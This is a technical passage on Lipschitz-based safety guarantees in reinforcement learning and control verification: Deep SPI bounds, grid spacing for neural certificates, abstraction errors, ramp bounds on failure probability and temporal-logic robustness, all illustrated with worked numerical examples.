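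The shape of the formula follows from the DeepMDP proof. Let $B$ be the average gap in value over the states that the old policy visits. The new policy chooses actions with different probabilities, but none is more than $D$ times as likely as before, so any average of errors grows by at most the factor $D$. This turns the earlier inequality into

$$B\le D\,\big(L_R+\gamma K_V L_P+\gamma B\big),$$

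and solving for $B$ puts $1/D-\gamma$ in the denominator. The starting state occurs once per episode, in a fraction $1/N$ of all steps, so the gap there can be $N$ times the average. This reproduces the theorem up to a factor of $\gamma$.

For the cart with $K_V=5$, $L_P=0.01$, exact rewards, $\gamma=0.9$ and episodes of 100 steps, the bound is 50 if the policy doesn't change and 95 if some action becomes 5 per cent more likely. Both exceed 10, the most that two values can differ when rewards are between 0 and 1. Most of the looseness comes from the factor $N$. The bound that uses the largest losses doesn't have this factor and would give 0.45.

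The permitted change is also small. At $\gamma=0.99$, $D$ must stay below 1.0101, so no action may become more than about 1 per cent more likely in one update. The practical algorithm builds on PPO, a widely used learning method that removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a chosen fraction but doesn't strictly enforce that limit. PPO users commonly set the fraction to 0.1 or 0.2, ten to twenty times what the theorem allows at that discount factor. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that strict enforcement is much harder in practice and present PPO as the alternative.

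*Deep SPI* differs from earlier uses of the DeepMDP losses mainly in how it trains the encoder. Since the policy acts on latent states, changing the encoder also changes the policy. If the transition and reward losses are simply added to PPO's objective, their effect on the encoder can move the policy far from the old one. Delgrange and colleagues instead subtract both losses from each action's estimated advantage, inside PPO's clipped objective.

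In a small maze observed as pixels, two cells seem equally good under the current policy, but a new action is very good in one and disastrous in the other. PPO's encoder merged the two cells, and its policy reached a return of about 4.8, while the *Deep SPI* encoder kept them apart and its policy reached about 8.

### Does continuity suffice on a bounded space?

A continuous function on a compact space need not be Lipschitz. The square root, for example, is continuous on the compact interval [0, 1], but its slope is unbounded near 0. *Deep SPI* remarks that restricting the model to continuous functions ensures Lipschitz continuity because the state and action spaces are compact, which is therefore false as stated.

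A latent model can run into this case when its transition network predicts a Gaussian next state and outputs the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so two predictions with the same mean and variances of 0 and 0.0001 are a Wasserstein distance of about 0.008 apart, 80 times the change in variance. This ratio grows without limit as the second variance approaches 0. The network's output can therefore be a Lipschitz function of the latent state while $K_P$ is infinite. A network that outputs the standard deviation, or keeps the variance above a fixed minimum, avoids the problem.

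Compactness does ensure a weaker property, which *Deep SPI* elsewhere calls "almost" Lipschitz continuity. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a constant $K$ such that outputs differ by at most $K$ times the input distance plus $\varepsilon$. For the square root, this bound holds with $\varepsilon=1/(4K)$, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ requires $K=25$.

If the model's value function were the square root, the duality step of the DeepMDP proof would give $K L_P+1/(4K)$. With $L_P=0.01$, this is smallest at $K=5$, where it equals 0.1. Hölder continuity with exponent one half gives the same value, $0.01^{1/2}$. A bound still holds, but the error enters as 0.1 instead of 0.01.

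Continuity on a compact space doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz constant below $1/\gamma$ either. The system that multiplies a position by 1.1 and caps it at $\pm1$ is continuous on a compact interval, but its Lipschitz constant is 1.1, which exceeds $1/\gamma$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

### Results on 57 Atari games

The experiments don't rely on the remark about continuity, because they use GroupSort networks with constant 1 for the latent reward and the latent transitions. This still doesn't guarantee that the theorem's constants are at most 1, for two reasons. First, those constants describe the model together with the policy, so a policy whose action probabilities change quickly between latent states can push the closed-loop constant above 1. Second, the transition network predicts a mixture of five Gaussians, and if the mixture probabilities vary with the latent state, a constant of 1 for the network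 doesn't imply $K_P\le1$. For example, with two components centred 10 apart, moving 0.1 of the probability from one to the other shifts the prediction by a Wasserstein distance of 1.

Delgrange and colleagues ran the algorithm on 57 Atari games, which they made random by repeating the previous action with probability 0.3 and starting each game after a random period of inactivity. *Deep SPI* scored higher in aggregate than both plain PPO and PPO with the DeepMDP losses, and its transition loss was lower than that of the DeepMDP version for most of training. These results support the way the algorithm trains its encoder, but they don't test the theorem, which concerns the gap between the value in the model and the value in the game.

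A variant called DreamSPI comes closer to such a test because it trains the policy entirely on trajectories that the model generates. It learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score over all 57 was below that of the baselines. Delgrange and colleagues attribute this to training the model only on fresh experience from the current policy, whereas most model-based methods also reuse old experience.

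## Extending a check from a grid of states to all states

Safety proofs use Lipschitz constants to limit the effect of a model's error, and also to extend a check from a grid of states to all states. Many proofs require a condition to hold at every state, but a computer can test it at only finitely many. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the tested quantity can change, so if the condition holds with enough margin at every grid point, it also holds at the states in between.

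### The spacing rule

Suppose a proof requires $g(x)>0$ at every state $x$, and $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$. A program evaluates $g$ on a grid and finds a value of at least $m$, the margin, at every grid point. If every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point $\tilde x$, then

$$g(x)\ge g(\tilde x)-K\tau\ge m-K\tau,$$

which is positive as long as $\tau<m/K$. The distance $\tau$ is the mesh of the grid, and it must stay below the margin divided by the constant. Doubling $K$ halves the permitted mesh, which multiplies the number of grid points by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

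The grid spacing needed for a given mesh also depends on how distance is measured. Research on neural certificates, which use this rule, usually adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. In a grid with spacing $h$, the centre of a cell is then $h$ away from the nearest grid point in two dimensions and $3h$ away in six. A mesh of $\tau$ therefore allows a spacing of $\tau$ in two dimensions but only $\tau/3$ in six.

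### Finite models of continuous systems

An engineer can turn a continuous random system into a finite one by dividing the state space into a grid of cells, picking a representative state in each, and giving every state in a cell its representative's transition probabilities. A model checker can then compute, for example, the probability of reaching a goal within $N$ steps.

Let $e_k$ be the largest gap between this probability in the real system and in the finite model when $k$ steps remain. Suppose no state is further than $\delta$ from its representative, and the next-state distributions of two states at distance $d$ have a total variation distance of at most $K_{TV}\,d$. Replacing a state with its representative then changes the average of the next step's probability by at most $K_{TV}\,\delta$, because probabilities span a range of at most 1. The rest of the gap is an average of gaps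 with $k-1$ steps left, so $e_k\le e_{k-1}+K_{TV}\,\delta$. If no cell crosses the edge of the goal, $e_0=0$, and hence

$$e_N\le N\,K_{TV}\,\delta.$$

For a cart that moves by a fixed displacement with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, $K_{TV}$ is about 4. Limiting the error to 0.01 over 100 steps requires $\delta=0.000025$, so the cells can be 0.00005 wide, and covering the interval from 0 to 1 takes 20,000 cells. If the standard deviation is 0.01, it takes 200,000. Without noise, $K_{TV}$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous at any cell size.

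Cells can differ in size. *FAUST²* (2014), a tool that builds such finite models, offers a uniform grid based on one global Lipschitz constant and adaptive grids based on local constants. The adaptive grids use smaller cells where the local error is higher.

*StocHy* (2019) describes a later tool that refines the cells step by step and produces an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is a range instead of a single number. The paper reports smaller errors and models with up to 12 continuous variables. Even three cells per axis make 531,441 cells in 12 dimensions, so a grid at that scale has to be coarse in most directions.

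Structure in the dynamics can reduce the storage a finite model needs. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) develops finite models in factored form, with error bounds. Suppose there are six variables with 100 cells each, and the next value of each variable depends on only two variables. Six tables of a million entries each then describe the dynamics, while a single transition matrix would have $10^{24}$ entries. Computing probabilities from the tables can still take a lot of computation, because a value function may need a separate entry for each of the $10^{12}$ combinations of cells.

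### Bounds that spread from sampled states

Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020), in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal is a Lipschitz function of the state, with a known constant $K_V$. Instead of using fixed cells, their algorithm stores lower and upper bounds on this probability at sampled states. It extends the bounds to other states by widening them by $K_V$ times the distance from the sampled state.

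For example, suppose $K_V=2$ and the probability at one sampled state lies between 0.30 and 0.32. The probability at an unsampled state 0.05 away must then lie between 0.20 and 0.42. If a second sample, 0.03 away from the unsampled state, has bounds of 0.38 and 0.40, the probability at the unsampled state must also lie between 0.32 and 0.46. It therefore lies between 0.32 and 0.42.

The algorithm can sample along simulated trajectories, so it need not spend effort on regions the system almost never reaches. It also handles problems with no time limit, whereas the error bound for cells grows with $N$. However, its upper bounds converge only if, under every policy, the system eventually enters with probability 1 either the goal or a known region from which the goal is unreachable. Grover and colleagues tested a prototype on one- and two-dimensional navigation problems, and present the work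 as theory, not as a competitor to specialised tools.

The Lipschitz constant has to be known in advance because samples can miss steep regions. For example, a probability that rises and falls periodically with the state can equal 1 at every sample and be lower in between.

### Certificates that decrease along the policy

A certificate is a function on states whose properties imply that the system behaves as required. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses a non-negative function $C$ whose expected value falls by at least some $\epsilon>0$ at every step outside a target region. Since $C$ cannot fall below zero, the system reaches the target with probability 1, and the expected number of steps from $x_0$ is at most $C(x_0)/\epsilon$.

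For the cart that moves halfway towards 0.8, the distance $C(x)=|x-0.8|$ is such a function. Each step halves the distance, so $C$ falls by at least 0.05 wherever the cart is more than 0.1 from 0.8. From position 0, the bound on the number of steps to come within 0.1 is $0.8/0.05=16$, and the cart actually takes 3.

For larger problems, Lechner and colleagues train a neural network as the certificate. A verifier tests the network on a grid and returns the points where the test fails, and a learner uses them to improve the network. To find the grid's mesh we need a Lipschitz constant for the expected decrease

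$$g(x)=C(x)-\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[C\big(f(x,\pi(x),\omega)\big)\big],$$

where $f$ gives the next state and $\omega$ is the random disturbance. Let $K_C$ be the constant of the certificate and $K_f$ that of the dynamics as a function of state and action together.

Take two states at distance $\tau$. The policy's actions differ by at most $K_\pi\tau$, so the two state–action pairs are at most $(1+K_\pi)\tau$ apart. Under the same disturbance, the next states are at most $K_f(1+K_\pi)\tau$ apart, and the certificate's values there differ by at most $K_C K_f(1+K_\pi)\tau$. The same limit holds for the averages over $\omega$. The first term, $C(x)$, adds at most $K_C\tau$, which gives the total constant

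$$K=K_C\big(K_f(1+K_\pi)+1\big).$$

With $K_C=2$, $K_f=1.5$ and $K_\pi=3$, the constant is $2\,(1.5\times4+1)=14$. A margin of 0.05 then requires a mesh below $0.05/14\approx0.0036$. On the unit square this takes 280 points per axis, or about 78,000 in total. In six dimensions, the same spacing would take about $5\times10^{14}$ points. If distance is measured as the sum of the coordinate differences, the spacing has to be three times finer, which takes about $3.5\times10^{17}$ points.

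The formula is loose because the sum $K_P+K_\pi K_P^a$ is loose. For the cart and its certificate, it gives a Lipschitz constant of $1\times(1\times1.5+1)=2.5$ for the decrease. The decrease is half the distance to 0.8, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0.5, and the formula leads to a grid five times finer than necessary.

The expected value in $g$ also needs a bound, because averaging random samples would give only a statistical estimate. Lechner and colleagues divide the range of disturbances into cells and pass intervals through the network's layers to compute an upper bound on its output for each cell.

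### Reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region

Certificates can also cover unsafe states. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) requires $C$ to be at most 1 at every starting state and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ at every unsafe state, and to decrease in expectation at every state outside the goal where $C$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or less and never increases on average reaches a level $\lambda$ with probability at most $1/\lambda$, so the system reaches the goal without entering the unsafe region with probability at least $\rho$.

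A high $\rho$ makes the certificate steep. If the starting states and the unsafe states are 0.5 apart, $C$ must rise from 1 to $1/(1-\rho)$ over that distance, so $K_C$ is at least 198 for $\rho=0.99$ and about 2 million for $\rho=0.999999$. But the decrease at a starting state can't exceed 1, because $C$ is at most 1 there and never negative. With $K_f=1.5$ and $K_\pi=3$ as before, a uniform grid on the unit square needs at least 1.9 million points for $\rho=0.99$ and about $2\times10^{14}$ for $\rho=0.999999$.

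In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to $\log\frac{1}{1-\rho}$. Over a distance of 0.5, this requires a Lipschitz constant of about 9 for $\rho=0.99$ and 28 for $\rho=0.999999$.

The logarithmic certificate also makes the check easier to pass. Suppose it equals 5 at a grid point, so the original certificate is $e^5\approx148$. With $\rho=0.9999$, a constant of 20 and a mesh of 0.001, the logarithmic check requires the expected next value of the original certificate to be below 145.5. A check based on the original certificate's global constant would subtract 200 from 148 and require a value below −51.6, which is impossible for a positive function. Badings and colleagues calculate that this second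 check would need a mesh more than 60 times finer in each dimension to match the logarithmic check.

The verifier refines the grid only where needed. If the condition fails at a grid point even without the margin, a finer grid can't help and the learner has to change the certificate. If the condition holds but without the required margin, the verifier splits that cell into smaller ones.

### Grid sizes and run times

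Lechner and colleagues verified two systems with two state variables each. The first needed a mesh of 0.002 and took 559 seconds. The second, a pendulum, needed a mesh of 0.01 and took 176 seconds. A square grid over the region between the target and the edge of their state space has about 105,000 points at the finer mesh and 4,200 at the coarser one. They acknowledge that the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space.

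*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* verified probabilities of 93.3, 92.1 and 90.4 per cent on three control tasks, with a time limit of three hours. Its training loss penalises large Lipschitz constants because they require a finer mesh. For poorly trained starting policies, the method found no certificate with the policy fixed. When it could also adjust the policy, it succeeded on two of the three tasks, and the guarantee applies to the adjusted policy.

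Badings and colleagues compared verifiers with and without their two improvements, the logarithm and a tighter bound on the networks' Lipschitz constants. The table gives the highest probability each version could verify on tasks with two state variables, and its average run time. A version counts as successful if at least eight of ten runs finished within 30 minutes.

| Task | Neither | Tighter constants | Logarithm | Both |
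|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.999 (699 s) | 0.9999 (545 s) | 0.999999 (51 s) | 0.999999 (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 0.99 (668 s) | 0.999999 (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 0.8 (721 s) | 0.9 (191 s) | 0.999999 (218 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 0.8 (252 s) | 0.99 (391 s) | 0.999999 (227 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |

The logarithm accounts for most of the gain in probability, but on the harder layout neither the logarithm nor the tighter constants were enough alone. Computing the tighter constants takes 0.2 seconds. A general-purpose solver usually needed more than 100 seconds to find constants better than these, which is too slow for a procedure that recomputes them in every round.

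With three state variables, the combined method verified 0.999999 on one task in about eight minutes and 0.9999 on another in about seven. With four variables, it verified 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. All the policies and certificates are small networks with three hidden layers of 128 units.

One alternative, passing intervals through the whole calculation, would remove $K$ from the decrease condition, but Badings and colleagues note that it requires piecewise linear upper and lower bounds on the dynamics. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the need for scalable methods acute and describes an approach by Rickard and colleagues that uses the training samples in place of the exact check, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof for every state.

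### When the constant is too low

Overestimating $K$ only adds computing time, but underestimating it can make the verifier accept a false certificate. In the example with $K=14$, suppose the true constant is 28. The check still passes at the grid points with a margin of 0.05, but at a state between two grid points the certificate might increase by 0.05 on average instead of decreasing. The proof would then be invalid even if the policy is safe, and the error would not appear in the verifier's output.

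The weak point is $K_f$, because the constants of the policy and the certificate come from network weights. Lechner and colleagues and the reach-avoid paper both assume that the user supplies $K_f$. The reach-avoid paper also infers that the dynamics are Lipschitz because they are continuous on a compact set, the same mistake as in *Deep SPI*. If no finite $K_f$ exists, no grid is fine enough for this method.

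A finer grid provides some protection, because a check with margin $m$ and mesh $\tau$ remains valid for every Lipschitz constant below $m/\tau$. If the margin is 0.05 and the mesh is 0.001, that limit is 50. With $K_C=2$ and $K_\pi=3$, the check then holds for any $K_f$ below 6, which is four times the assumed value of 1.5. Publishing $m/\tau$ with the result would let readers judge how much error in $K_f$ the proof allows.

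If $f$ is a learned model, its Lipschitz constant is computable, but the certificate then holds for the model. By duality, the expected next value of $C$ in the real system can exceed the model's by at most $K_C L_P$, where $L_P$ is the largest transition loss. The margin has to cover both errors:

$$m>K\tau+K_C L_P.$$

With $K_C=2$ and $L_P=0.01$, the model's error uses up 0.02 of the 0.05 margin. The mesh must then shrink to about 0.0021, which raises the number of grid points on the unit square from 78,000 to about 218,000. At $L_P=0.025$, the error uses up the whole margin, and no grid is fine enough.

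Knuth and colleagues bound the largest transition loss using a constant estimated with 97.5 per cent confidence. A certified success probability of 99.9999 per cent would be far more precise than this evidence supports.

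## Failure indicators and signed distance to the unsafe region

The failure indicator has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary of the unsafe region, even between states that are arbitrarily close together. A certificate can have one because it rises gradually from the starting states to the unsafe ones. A transfer bound for failures therefore requires replacing either the indicator or the distance used in the bound.

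### What a small Wasserstein error allows

If the real cart stops exactly at the wall and the model predicts a position just short of it, the Wasserstein distance can be arbitrarily small, but the real failure probability is 1 and the predicted one is 0. A small Wasserstein error therefore does not by itself guarantee that the predicted failure probability is accurate.

Optimisation often produces trajectories close to the unsafe region. The shortest path around an obstacle touches it, so a policy trained for speed in a model tends to pass just outside the boundary, where a small model error is most likely to cause a collision.

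Random disturbances repair only part of the problem. With the indicator as the cost, the value function satisfies

$$V(s)=\mathbf 1_F(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $F$ is the unsafe region and $\mathbf 1_F$ its indicator. Noise in the transitions can make the average over next states continuous, but the first term still jumps, and $V$ then jumps by exactly 1 at the boundary.

### Lipschitz assumptions about collision costs

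The transfer bound of As and colleagues contains the Lipschitz constant of the cost value function, which they assume is finite for every policy. The costs in their experiments are mostly counts of violations. The walking robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint angle exceeds 75 per cent of its limit. In a simulated navigation task, the agent incurs a cost of 1 for touching a vase and 1 for standing in a hazard zone. The race car incurs a cost of 1 for leaving its arena and a cost equal to its kinetic energy for touching an obstacle. The cost therefore jumps whenever the moving car touches an obstacle, though the jump is a quarter as large at half the speed.

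With such costs, the value function jumps at the boundary unless the expected future cost falls by the same amount. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover these experiments, and the evidence for the method is empirical. In all six simulated tasks, the penalty that As and colleagues added to the cost was larger than the measured gap between training and test cost, although for a simulated humanoid it was barely larger. On the real race car, they also tried the simpler precaution of training with a lower cost budget. Even with a budget of zero, the car exceeded its real limit, partly because training did not reach zero cost in simulation.

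In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) transfer a driving policy from a simulator to a full-size van. Their reward combines a score from a vision-language model with task signals (speed, lane deviation and a collision indicator). They describe the task signals as differentiable and the task reward as "Lipschitz by construction", but the collision indicator is neither differentiable nor Lipschitz.

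The error matters because their theorem bounds the loss of reward on the van by three terms, two of which are proportional to $K_R$. Those two cover errors in image processing and in steering, and a collision indicator in the reward makes both infinite. The third term covers the difference between simulated and real observations and requires only that rewards be bounded.

In their steering analysis, if the van's path deviates from the commanded curvature by at most $\epsilon$, its sideways displacement after $T$ seconds at speed $v$ is at most $v^2T^2\epsilon/2$. At the van's initial test limit of 15 km/h, a curvature error of 0.001 per metre can displace it by about 0.22 metres in five seconds. A van that would have cleared a parked car by a metre will still clear it, but one that would have cleared it by 0.2 metres may hit it. The analysis can therefore transfer a statement about clearance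 but not one about collision reward.

Ending an episode at a boundary has a similar effect. In the simulator, Huang and colleagues end an episode when the car collides or strays more than 3 metres from the lane centre, and they train with $\gamma=0.98$. Even with a smooth reward, such as a constant 1 per step, the car's value could be close to 50 at 2.99 metres and would be 0 at 3.01 metres.

Grover and colleagues assume that the highest achievable probability of reaching a target is Lipschitz continuous. This probability is 1 inside the target, so if the condition holds across the target's edge, the probability just outside must be close to 1. That is plausible for a parking bay that a car can enter from any nearby position. But suppose the target is a wall and every available action moves the cart at least 0.05 away from it. The probability of hitting the wall is then 0 from position 0.999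 and 1 at the wall. Assuming the condition only between states outside the target is safer, since the value inside is already known.

### A ramp in place of the step

Let $\mathrm{dist}(s,F)$ be the distance from a state to the unsafe region, and choose a width $\varepsilon$. The ramp

$$h_\varepsilon(s)=\max\Big\{0,\;1-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(s,F)}{\varepsilon}\Big\}$$

equals 1 in the unsafe region, falls to 0 at distance $\varepsilon$ and stays there. Its Lipschitz constant is $1/\varepsilon$. It is never below the failure indicator, and never above the indicator of the wider region $F_\varepsilon$, which contains all states within $\varepsilon$ of $F$.

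Let $P$ be the real distribution of the next state, $\bar P$ the model's prediction and $W$ the Wasserstein distance between them. Duality applies to the ramp, so

$$P(F)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[h_\varepsilon]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[h_\varepsilon]+\frac{W}{\varepsilon}\;\le\;\bar P(F_\varepsilon)+\frac{W}{\varepsilon}.$$

The real failure probability is at most the model's probability of coming within $\varepsilon$ of failure, plus $W/\varepsilon$. With $W=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the second term is 0.1, so if the model comes within 0.1 of the wall with probability 0.02, the real cart hits it with probability at most 0.12.

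The additional term sometimes equals the gap exactly. Suppose the model always predicts position 0.9, and the real cart stops there nine times out of ten but otherwise hits the wall. A tenth of the probability mass has to travel 0.1, so $W=0.01$. The predicted position is always 0.1 from the wall, yet the real failure probability is 0.1.

A wider ramp reduces $W/\varepsilon$ but counts more of the model's harmless near misses. If the model's prediction is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it lies within $\varepsilon$ of the wall with probability $\varepsilon$, and the bound is $\varepsilon+W/\varepsilon$. The best width is $\sqrt W$, which gives a bound of $2\sqrt W$. For $W=0.01$ the bound is 0.2, and for $W=0.0001$ it is 0.02. Reducing the model's error a hundredfold improves the bound only tenfold, as with a Hölder exponent of one half.

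The term $W/\varepsilon$ also follows from the plan that moves the predicted distribution onto the real one with the smallest average distance, $W$. Any mass that starts more than $\varepsilon$ from the unsafe region and ends inside it moves more than $\varepsilon$. Because the average distance is $W$, at most a fraction $W/\varepsilon$ of the mass can move that far.

Better information about the error can tighten the bound. If some transport plan has a root-mean-square distance of 0.01, the additional term for $\varepsilon=0.1$ is $(0.01/0.1)^2=0.01$ instead of 0.1. If some plan moves no mass more than 0.01, the width $\varepsilon$ can be 0.01 and the additional term disappears. This happens when the model reproduces the system's noise exactly and only its mean is off by 0.01.

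The ramp can also bring the walking robot of As and colleagues closer to their theorem. Their simulated cost starts at 75 per cent of a joint's hardware limit. A ramp that rises from 0 at that point to 1 at the limit is never below the indicator for exceeding the limit and never above the simulated cost. The number of hardware-limit violations on the real robot is therefore at most the simulated cost plus an error term that uses the ramp's value function.

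For a joint with a limit of 1 radian, the ramp has a slope of 4 per radian. If the closed-loop constant $K$ satisfies $\gamma K=0.9$, then $K_V$ is at most 40. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an average Wasserstein error of 0.001, the error term is $99\times40\times0.001\approx4$ discounted violations out of a possible 100. This bound is nontrivial but loose, and it depends on the robot's closed-loop dynamics being Lipschitz.

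### Summing over a horizon

One way to extend the ramp inequality to $N$ steps is to apply it at every real state. At each step, the probability that the real system fails next is at most the model's one-step probability of coming within $\varepsilon$ of failure, plus $L_P/\varepsilon$, where $L_P$ is the largest transition loss. Over $N$ steps, the $L_P/\varepsilon$ terms add up to $N L_P/\varepsilon$. The sum has no Lipschitz constant because each prediction starts from a real state. But an engineer can evaluate the model's one-step probabilities only at states the real system has reached, so this version is mainly useful for monitoring a running system.

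To obtain a bound before deployment, we have to compare whole trajectories. Pair the real trajectory with a rollout of the model, choosing the cheapest transport plan at each step. The average distance between the two at step $t$ is then at most $\delta_t=\Delta(1+K+\dots+K^{t-1})$, where $\Delta$ is the largest one-step error and $K$ the closed-loop constant. If the real system fails and the rollout never comes within $\varepsilon$ of failure, the two must be more than $\varepsilon$ apart at some step. At step $t$ this has probability at most $\delta_t/\varepsilon$. Hence

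$$\Pr(\text{real failure within }N\text{ steps})\le\Pr(\text{rollout comes within }\varepsilon\text{ of }F)+\frac1\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{N}\delta_t .$$

The table gives the additional term for 20 steps with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Predictions | Additional term for a one-step error of 0.01 | One-step error for which the term is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted from each real state | 2 | 0.00005 |
| Rollout, $K=0.5$ | 3.8 | 0.000026 |
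| Rollout, $K=1$ | 21 | 0.0000048 |
| Rollout, $K=1.1$ | 43 | 0.0000023 |

All the bounds in the middle column are useless. Even a strongly contracting system needs a model about 400 times more accurate than the cart's. This is because an average error of 0.01 allows rare large errors, and the sum allows for a new one at every step. If the error instead has a fixed upper limit, the trajectories are never more than $\delta_t$ apart at step $t$, and no sum is needed.

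### Signed distance and robustness

The signed distance $\ell(s)$ is the distance from $s$ to the boundary of the unsafe region $F$, positive outside $F$ and negative inside. It has Lipschitz constant 1. For two states outside $F$, this follows from the triangle inequality, since $\mathrm{dist}(s_1,F)\le d(s_1,s_2)+\mathrm{dist}(s_2,F)$, and the same argument works for two states inside. If one state is outside and the other inside, the straight line between them crosses the boundary. Each state's distance to the boundary is at most its distance to the crossing point, so the sum of the two distances, which equals $|\ell(s_1)-\ell(s_2)|$, is at most $d(s_1,s_2)$.

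Many requirements concern whole trajectories, such as "reach the charging station within 50 steps and never touch a wall". They can be written as temporal logic formulas, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". Fainekos and Pappas (2009) and Donzé and Maler (2010) gave such formulas a numerical value, called robustness, in addition to a truth value. The robustness $\rho(\varphi,t)$ of a formula $\varphi$ at step $t$ is computed from the values of its parts.

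| Formula | Robustness at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| State lies in a region | Signed distance, positive inside the region |
| Not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi,t)$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | $\min\{\rho(\varphi,t),\rho(\psi,t)\}$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | $\max\{\rho(\varphi,t),\rho(\psi,t)\}$ |
| Always $\varphi$ for $N$ steps | $\min$ of $\rho(\varphi,t')$ for $t'$ from $t$ to $t+N$ |
| Eventually $\varphi$ within $N$ steps | $\max$ of $\rho(\varphi,t')$ for $t'$ from $t$ to $t+N$ |
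| $\varphi$ until $\psi$, within $N$ steps | $\max$ over $t'$ from $t$ to $t+N$ of $\min\{\rho(\psi,t'),\ \rho(\varphi,t'')\text{ for all }t''\text{ from }t\text{ to }t'-1\}$ |

A trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if negative. A robustness of 0 is inconclusive.

Robustness has the same Lipschitz constant as the signed distances because taking a minimum or maximum preserves it. For the maximum, the argument is the same as for the best action in the optimal value function. A minimum is minus the maximum of the negated functions, and changing the sign doesn't affect the constant. If we define the distance between two trajectories as their largest distance at any step, every formula in the table therefore has constant 1, however many operators it contains. When the real trajectory stays within $e$ of the predicted one, its robustness is at least the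 predicted robustness minus $e$.

For the cart, the requirement "never touch the wall for 20 steps" has a robustness equal to the smallest clearance. Suppose the model predicts a smallest clearance of 0.3 and is wrong by at most 0.01 per step. With fixed displacements, $K=1$ and the error after 20 steps is at most 0.2, so the real cart stays at least 0.1 from the wall. For a system with $K=1.1$, the accumulated error can reach 0.57, so a predicted clearance of 0.3 does not rule out a collision over all 20 steps. It does rule one out for the first 14 steps, when the error is at most 0.28. Ruling one out for all 20 steps would require a one-step error below about 0.0052.

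Comparing the smallest clearance with the largest error is unnecessarily strict, because the two may occur at different steps. Suppose the system with $K=1.1$ comes closest to the wall at step 5, with a clearance of 0.3, and then moves steadily away, reaching 0.7 at step 20. The error is at most 0.06 at step 5 and 0.57 at step 20. The predicted clearance exceeds the possible error at every step, so the guarantee holds.

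The recursive definition can also understate how safe a trajectory is. Every position satisfies the formula "the position is at most 0.5 or at least 0.5", so no error could violate it. But at position 0.6 its robustness is $\max\{-0.1,\,0.1\}=0.1$, and at 0.5 it is 0. How an engineer writes a formula can therefore affect whether a guarantee transfers.

### Average robustness

In a random system, the average robustness also transfers. For a requirement on a single state, the averages in the model and in reality differ by at most the Wasserstein distance. Over $N$ steps, they differ by at most the sum of the $\delta_t$, which is not divided by $\varepsilon$ as it is in the bound on failure probability.

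But average robustness doesn't determine the probability of satisfying the requirement. If the robustness is $+1$ with probability 0.9 and $-1$ with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8, although one run in ten fails. The average limits the failure probability only if we also know the highest possible robustness. If that is 1, an average of 0.8 allows at most 20 per cent failures, because a failing run contributes at most 0 to the average. If the robustness can reach 10, the same average allows up to 92 per cent.

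We can bound the violation probability itself by applying the ramp to the robustness of the whole formula. The derivation over $N$ steps is the same, with this robustness in place of the clearance. The real probability of violating the formula is then at most the model's probability that the robustness is $\varepsilon$ or less, plus the same sum of $\delta_t/\varepsilon$.

### Safety over an unlimited horizon

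The minimum over a trajectory can also define a value function for safety, as the largest clearance that some policy can maintain forever. For deterministic dynamics $f$, this value satisfies

$$V(s)=\min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}.$$

If the value function is positive at $s$, failure is avoidable from $s$. Over $N$ steps, its Lipschitz constant is at most the largest of $1,K_P,\dots,K_P^N$. If $K_P>1$, this bound increases without limit as $N$ grows, and the infinite-horizon value function may be discontinuous.

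Suppose a position grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step, the policy can push it by up to 0.05 in either direction, and the track ends at $\pm2$. Positions 1 or more from the centre are unsafe. At 0.5, a push of 0.05 exactly cancels the growth, so the system can stay there forever and the value is 0.5. At 0.501, the excess over 0.5 grows by 10 per cent per step even with the full push, so the system becomes unsafe after 66 steps and ends at 2, where the signed distance is $-1$. The value therefore falls from 0.5 to $-1$ at the edge of the set from which failure is avoidable, although the signed distance and the dynamics are both Lipschitz.

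Fisac and colleagues (2019) add a discount factor to the equation:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}.$$

If $V$ has constant $k$ on the right-hand side, the new constant is at most $(1-\gamma)+\gamma\max\{1,K_Pk\}$. For $K_P\ge1$ and $\gamma K_P<1$, repeating this step gives the limit

$$K_V\le\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma K_P}.$$

In the example, $K_P=1.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ give $K_V\le10$, and the slope of the value function comes arbitrarily close to 10 just above position 0.5.

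Discounting enlarges the set of states with positive value. The term $(1-\gamma)\ell(s)$ is positive whenever the current state is safe, so the discounted value is never below the undiscounted one and can be positive even where failure is certain. With $\gamma=0.9$, position 0.6 has a value of about 0.18, but the system fails from there after 17 steps under any policy. All positions up to about 0.68 have positive values, whereas the true limit is 0.5.

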